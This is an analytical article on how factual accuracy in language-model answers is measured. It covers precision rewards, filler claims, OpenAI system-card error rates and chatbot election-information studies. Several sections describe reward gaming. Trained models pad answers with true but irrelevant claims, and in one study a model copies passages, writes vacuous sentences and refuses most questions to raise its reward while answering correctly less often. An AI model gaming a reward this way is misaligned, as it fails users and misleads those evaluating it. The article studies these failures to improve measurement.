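Suppose an answer has 14 relevant claims, 10 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference answer. It scores 10/15 + 0.1, or 0.77. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the first term to 20/25, or 0.80, so the padded answer scores higher even if it loses the 0.1 because the judge now prefers the reference answer.

Chen and colleagues saw this problem in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers added the relevance term to prevent such answers, and compared versions of the reward on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

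| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama 3.1 8B) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision slightly, but a larger weight on detail reduced the win rate again.

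### Five training methods on one base model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent comparison of FactGRPO and four other methods. They trained each on Llama 3.1 8B and scored the long answers with VeriScore. The methods reward different things:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers and favours the one with more of its claims supported.
- FactAlign favours answers whose F1@100 from SAFE is above the model's own average, and also uses labels for individual sentences.
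- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and factuality.
- FAITH uses a reward model trained on short reference answers, along with an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

A language model also labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The table gives precision in per cent with and without credit for irrelevant claims. The general instructions are fact-seeking requests from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

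| Model | Biographies | Biographies, relevant only | Instructions | Instructions, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

FAITH's biography score comes from answers of about three words, with 0.4 supported claims on average. Many of its answers to the general instructions contained no claims and so scored zero. Excluding those answers would raise its precision on the general instructions from 10.1% to 78.1%.

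Among models that answered at length, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one filler claim. The relevance filter lowered these models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. In one FactGRPO answer, the model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 from the precision term. Another answer gave facts about the Shaolin Temple instead of a biography of a humorist called Shaolin and received 0.84. Both answers came from a first run without the relevance term, but including that term could not have lowered either reward because it only adds points.

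These results show that the reward gives credit for filler, but they are weaker evidence that FactGRPO taught the model to write it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the bottom of the range, and the filter lowered the untrained model's biography score more than FactGRPO's. On general instructions, however, FactGRPO's score dropped the most, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer, but the formula would produce the same pattern for any supported claims.

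They also trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference in these runs, but Chen and colleagues found a clear effect with full training. The comparison therefore does not show that FactGRPO fails at full scale.

### The audit of 300 claims

Language models produced both the verdicts and the relevance labels, so two of the authors checked 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They took 50 claims from each model and balanced the sample across the four combinations of supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant. The table covers only the claims that both of them labeled the same way.

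| Automatic label | Share the annotators confirmed |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims that the evidence supported, so its precision scores are probably too low. If 97% of the biography claims it accepted and 35% of those it rejected were supported, as in the annotated sample, the untrained model's precision would be about 57% (0.97 × 35.1 + 0.35 × 64.9) instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample was deliberately balanced and leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed.

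The relevance filter also rejects too many claims. Nearly half of those it removed were relevant, so it overstates the amount of filler. If only 55% of the removals were justified, the drop in precision would be about 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general instructions. The count of 178 to 223 biographies is probably too high for the same reason. Precision after filtering is therefore too low, because the verifier rejects some true claims and the filter discards some relevant ones.

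In this sample, VeriScore missed fewer than a tenth of the unsupported claims, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it missed half on another dataset. The annotators here, much like the verifier, judged claims from up to ten search results, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Two annotators are also too few to settle how often VeriScore misses unsupported claims, especially since they agreed on only 78% of the verdicts about web evidence.

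### Evidence and the recall budget

Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points, and the untrained model's score dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%. The largest gap between the untrained model and a trained model that gave long answers was 7 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

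The order of the models also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. This is possibly because an article about a person rarely supports general statements about that person's profession, so off-topic filler earns less credit. Amatya and colleagues do not test this explanation. A single article would also fail to support many true and relevant claims, and trivial facts about the right person could still raise the score, as the CORE experiments show.

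Filler also raises recall until the number of supported claims reaches the budget K. Suppose a biography has 28 claims, 12 of them supported, and K is 20. Its F1@20 is 2 × 12 / (28 + 20), or 50%. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises F1@20 to 34/53, or 64%, and precision from 43% to 52%. With a higher K, more of these claims can raise recall.

K also depends on which models are compared, because it is usually the median number of claims in their answers. Amatya and colleagues calculated K for several groups of models and got values from 5 to 29 for biographies. The untrained model's answers scored 0.442 with the lowest K and 0.331 with the highest. With K fixed at 20, FactGRPO beat the untrained model by 0.017 after relevance filtering, a statistically significant gain. Adding FactGRPO's second run to the group would have raised K to 23, and the gain would no longer have been significant.

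### When training removes the answer

Rewarding a model for the share of its text that is supported can also lead it to leave out what the reader asked for. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. Exact match measures whether the text contains the correct short answer. A sentence is vacuous if a checker accepts it given only the question, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

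| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Copied text | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

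All three trained versions earned a higher reward than the original model but gave the correct answer less often. With the reward alone, the model mostly copied short passages. Penalising copying led it to write empty sentences and refuse most questions. This is stronger evidence of learned behaviour than the FactGRPO reproduction, because exact match measures the key information separately from the reward.

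Pham and colleagues' own method gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. Across their tests, it reduced the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. It gives no extra credit to the sentence that answers the question.

### Relevance and importance

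A claim is relevant if it concerns what the user asked about, and important if the answer would be much worse without it. Amatya and colleagues' rules count any fact about a person's life, family, education, career or legacy as relevant to a biography. The name of the person's primary school therefore passes the filter, as does the achievement that made them famous.

The relevance filter appears to give irrelevant claims no credit but still count them in the total, so that a true but irrelevant claim lowers precision as much as a false one. On general instructions, the published averages for the untrained model are 29.4 claims per answer, of which 19.9 were supported and 15.9 were both supported and relevant. Removing the four supported but irrelevant claims from both the supported count and the total would lower precision by about 5 points, but the reported drop is 12.7.

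The next table shows both versions of the filter applied to the planet answers. The padded answers have 22 extra true claims about telescopes, and the only vital claim is the number of planets.

| Answer | Precision | Filtered, filler stays in total | Filtered, filler leaves total | Vital precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says eight, calls Saturn the largest | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Says nine | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
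| Says nine, padded | 97.7% | 47.7% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Says eight, all correct, padded | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |

Neither filter treats "nine" and the mistake about Saturn differently, because both errors are relevant and each counts once. If the total includes filler, the unpadded wrong answer scores 45 points higher than the padded correct one. Padding is a fault, but most readers would prefer a correct answer with some irrelevant material to a concise wrong one.

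*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model splits the answer into units, and precision is the share that are both necessary and correct. Filler therefore lowers precision even if it is true. Recall comes from a rubric that weights its items by importance, so a missing or wrong key fact can lower recall substantially if the rubric gives it enough weight.

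Luo and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, a yes-or-no reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency, so padding cannot make up for an error. However, this reward would penalise "nine" and the mistake about Saturn equally, and an answer could avoid the penalty by leaving out the number of planets.

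## Counting answers with a major error in deployed chatbots

If graders marked each answer pass or fail and ignored small mistakes, the answer "nine" would fail and the one that gets Saturn wrong would pass. OpenAI has used a measure of this kind for ChatGPT. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document released with the model, gives the share of answers with at least one major factual error alongside the share of all claims that are false.

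The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A grader, which was another language model with web access, extracted the claims from each answer and identified major and minor errors. The two measures are:

False claim rate = claims with a major or minor error / all claims

Major-error rate = answers with at least one major false claim / all answers

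The test covered GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main, which answer quickly, and o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking, which reason before answering. The first three columns of figures come from a chart by OpenAI. The last column is an estimate of the average number of false claims per answer, C × e / (1 − e), where C is the average number of correct claims per answer and e is the share of all claims that are false.

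| Model | False claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

OpenAI has since replaced all four models, so these figures show how the measure behaves and say little about chatbots in late 2026.

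### Two sizes of progress

The false claim rate fell by 26% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, and the major-error rate fell by 44%. The same rates fell by 65% and 78% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. GPT-4o had the highest false claim rate, but o3 had the highest major-error rate. The two models were close on both measures, and OpenAI does not report how many answers it graded, so the difference in ranking could be due to chance.

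Part of the difference comes from length, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. The average gpt-5-main answer had 13% fewer correct claims than the average GPT-4o answer and 38% fewer false ones (about 0.63, compared with 1.01). Shorter answers therefore account for about 12 of the 18 points between the 26% and 44% reductions. For the reasoning models, false claims per answer fell by 70%, so length accounts for only about 5 of the 13 points between the 65% and 78% reductions.

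The rest must come from the errors themselves. For every 100 false claims, GPT-4o and o3 each had about 20 answers with a major error, gpt-5-main had 19 and gpt-5-thinking had 14. Either a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, or its major errors were concentrated in fewer answers. The published figures don't show which.

Unlike precision, the major-error rate does not improve when a model pads its answers with true filler. But it misses answers that leave out the key fact, as VITAL's precision flag does. The number of correct claims per answer helps show when a model has improved its rate by saying less, although that count includes filler.

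### What the validation covered

OpenAI checked the grader by having people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. These reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans".

That is plausible, since Seo and colleagues found many mistakes in the human labels of older benchmarks. But 75% agreement is low when most claims are true. Suppose the sample had the same mix as GPT-4o's answers, in which the grader rejected 12.9% of claims. A person who accepted every claim would have agreed with the grader 87% of the time. For agreement to fall to 75%, people must have rejected claims that the grader accepted in at least 12% of all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the grader finding more errors than they did. The sample therefore probably contained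 more suspected errors than ordinary traffic. OpenAI does not report the sample's size or composition, or how many of the disagreements were missed errors and how many were false alarms.

The check also started from the grader's own list of claims, so it could not reveal errors in claims the grader had failed to extract.

The larger gap is that OpenAI does not define "major" or report any check of how the grader separated major errors from minor ones. People and the grader could therefore agree that a claim about Saturn is false but disagree about whether the error is major. An appendix to the system card includes two grading prompts, but they are for a separate test on LongFact and biography questions, in which o3 marked each claim as true, false or unsure and did not grade severity.

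If the grader had judged severity more or less strictly for all models alike, the rates would change more than the comparisons between models. For example, if it had called one in ten of the minor errors major, and errors occur independently, GPT-4o's major-error rate would rise from 20.6% to 26.5% and gpt-5-main's from 11.6% to 15.9%. gpt-5-main's rate would then be 40% lower than GPT-4o's, instead of 44% lower. The corresponding reduction for the reasoning models would be 74% instead of 78%. The comparisons would be less reliable if the grader judged severity differently for different models, for example by treating a confident error as worse than a hedged one.

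False alarms matter more as models improve. If the grader wrongly rejected 1% of true claims and called a fifth of those supposed errors major, it would wrongly fail about 1.4% of answers from both GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking. That is a small part of GPT-4o's major-error rate of 20.6% but almost a third of gpt-5-thinking's rate of 4.8%.

### Changes since GPT-5

OpenAI still used the major-error rate in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the GPT-5.2 reasoning model as on par with, or slightly better than, its predecessors. With browsing, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were false in each of five areas, including law and finance.

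In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. It also acknowledged that the models it used to find errors can make mistakes.

Figures from the GPT-5.2 card suggest that the test had changed since August. According to AIgazine, a site that covers AI, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of false claims fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in the new card, while the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If answers still contained about 7.5 claims, 100 answers would have only about eight false claims, and at least seven of those would have to be major to produce the new rate. The August rate required only about one in seven false claims to be major. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims, or tested a later version of the model.

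By July 2026, OpenAI had published a different measure. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

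A flag shows that an error mattered enough for someone to report it, a human judgement that the 2025 measure lacked. However, people can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong date may never trace the problem to the chatbot.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again reported the share of false claims, and added the share of answers with at least one factual error of any kind. It used three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations with user-flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets.

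The high-stakes set accounts for the user's situation in its choice of questions, but it does not grade how serious each error is. A medical answer would count as faulty whether it gave the wrong drug dose or the wrong year of approval. OpenAI also chose all three sets for their difficulty and warns that the results do not show how common errors are in ordinary use.

Counting any error gives much higher rates than counting only major ones. If the false claims in the 2025 test were spread independently across answers, about 63% of GPT-4o's answers would have contained at least one, three times the share with a major error. For gpt-5-thinking, it would be 29%, six times its major-error rate. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking would shrink from 78% to 57%. These estimates would be lower if errors clustered in the same answers, but a rate from the 2025 card and one from August 2026 would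 still measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that safety scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because graders and datasets change.

### Errors that could cost a vote

Studies of election information judge an error's severity by what could happen to someone who follows the answer. In October 2026, Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported early results on November 2, the day before the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step. By that standard, more than half of the faulty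 answers were unlikely to affect anyone's vote.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the testing through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found similar answers on the website.

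A larger published study shows how people drew such a line. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states and asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish. Before grading, they used official sources to compile a reference answer for each question, with the deadlines, procedures and exceptions a voter would need. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then assigned the codes. The table shows the results for the 900 English answers.

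| Code | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Current, clear and complete for the question | 71% |
| Incomplete | Correct at its core, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or cast an invalid ballot | 16% |
| Outdated | Presents old dates or recently changed laws as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the reference answer or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | 6% |

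De la Fuente and colleagues combine the last two groups and conclude that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead users and affect their ability to vote. In two of those answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The 12% excludes incomplete answers, even though the coding rules define these by the risk that an attempt to vote will fail. The summary describes them more mildly, as accurate answers that lack useful information such as key deadlines. On a literal reading of the coding rules, the share of answers that could make someone lose their vote is closer to 29%. The 12% also includes every inaccurate answer, from a wrong election date to a wrong contact that the voter might never need.

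This helps explain why the two studies' findings on severity seem to conflict. They found similar shares of outdated or inaccurate answers, 13.9% and 12%, but Dewey Square Group counted only some of these as potentially misleading, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues counted them all. The chatbots, questions and dates also differed, so the similar totals may be a coincidence.

The figure is higher still when any factual error counts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Reported rates of faulty election answers therefore range from 6% to 90%, depending partly on what counts as a fault.

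### Omissions in the Spanish answers

The share of accurate and complete answers fell 16 points, from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%, which accounts for only 6 of those points. Most of the other 10 came from answers that had the core information right but lacked exceptions or details a voter needed to act on it. A major-error rate counts false statements, so it would include the 6-point rise but miss most of the other 10 points.

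The results for individual models are less certain. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, and the other four to between 61% and 66%. Each percentage is based on 150 answers, so the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made errors more common than they would be nationwide. They queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, a practice Anthropic objected to in the other study.

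The coding involves judgement. Analysts independently reviewed 300 answers to check consistency, and compared English and Spanish answers side by side where the codes differed most. Because a language model had already checked for faults, the analysts may have paid less attention to any it missed.

### Central errors and consequential errors

VITAL's labels measure how important a claim is to the question, which can differ from how much harm an error in it would do. "Nine planets" is wrong on the only point the user asked about, but it may do no harm outside an exam. If someone asks whether Ohio allows voting by mail, the central claim is "yes". An answer could get that right but give a deadline a week too late, and the user could miss the chance to vote as a result. A model that labels claims by how directly they answer the question might mark the deadline as "okay". OpenAI's "major" could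 refer to errors on the central point, errors with serious consequences, or a mixture that varies from prompt to prompt.

Judging an error's consequences also requires knowing what the user needs to do. De la Fuente and colleagues could specify this in advance in their reference answers because they had only 150 questions, all about voting. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations have no reference answers, so a grader must infer from the conversation what the user will do with the information.
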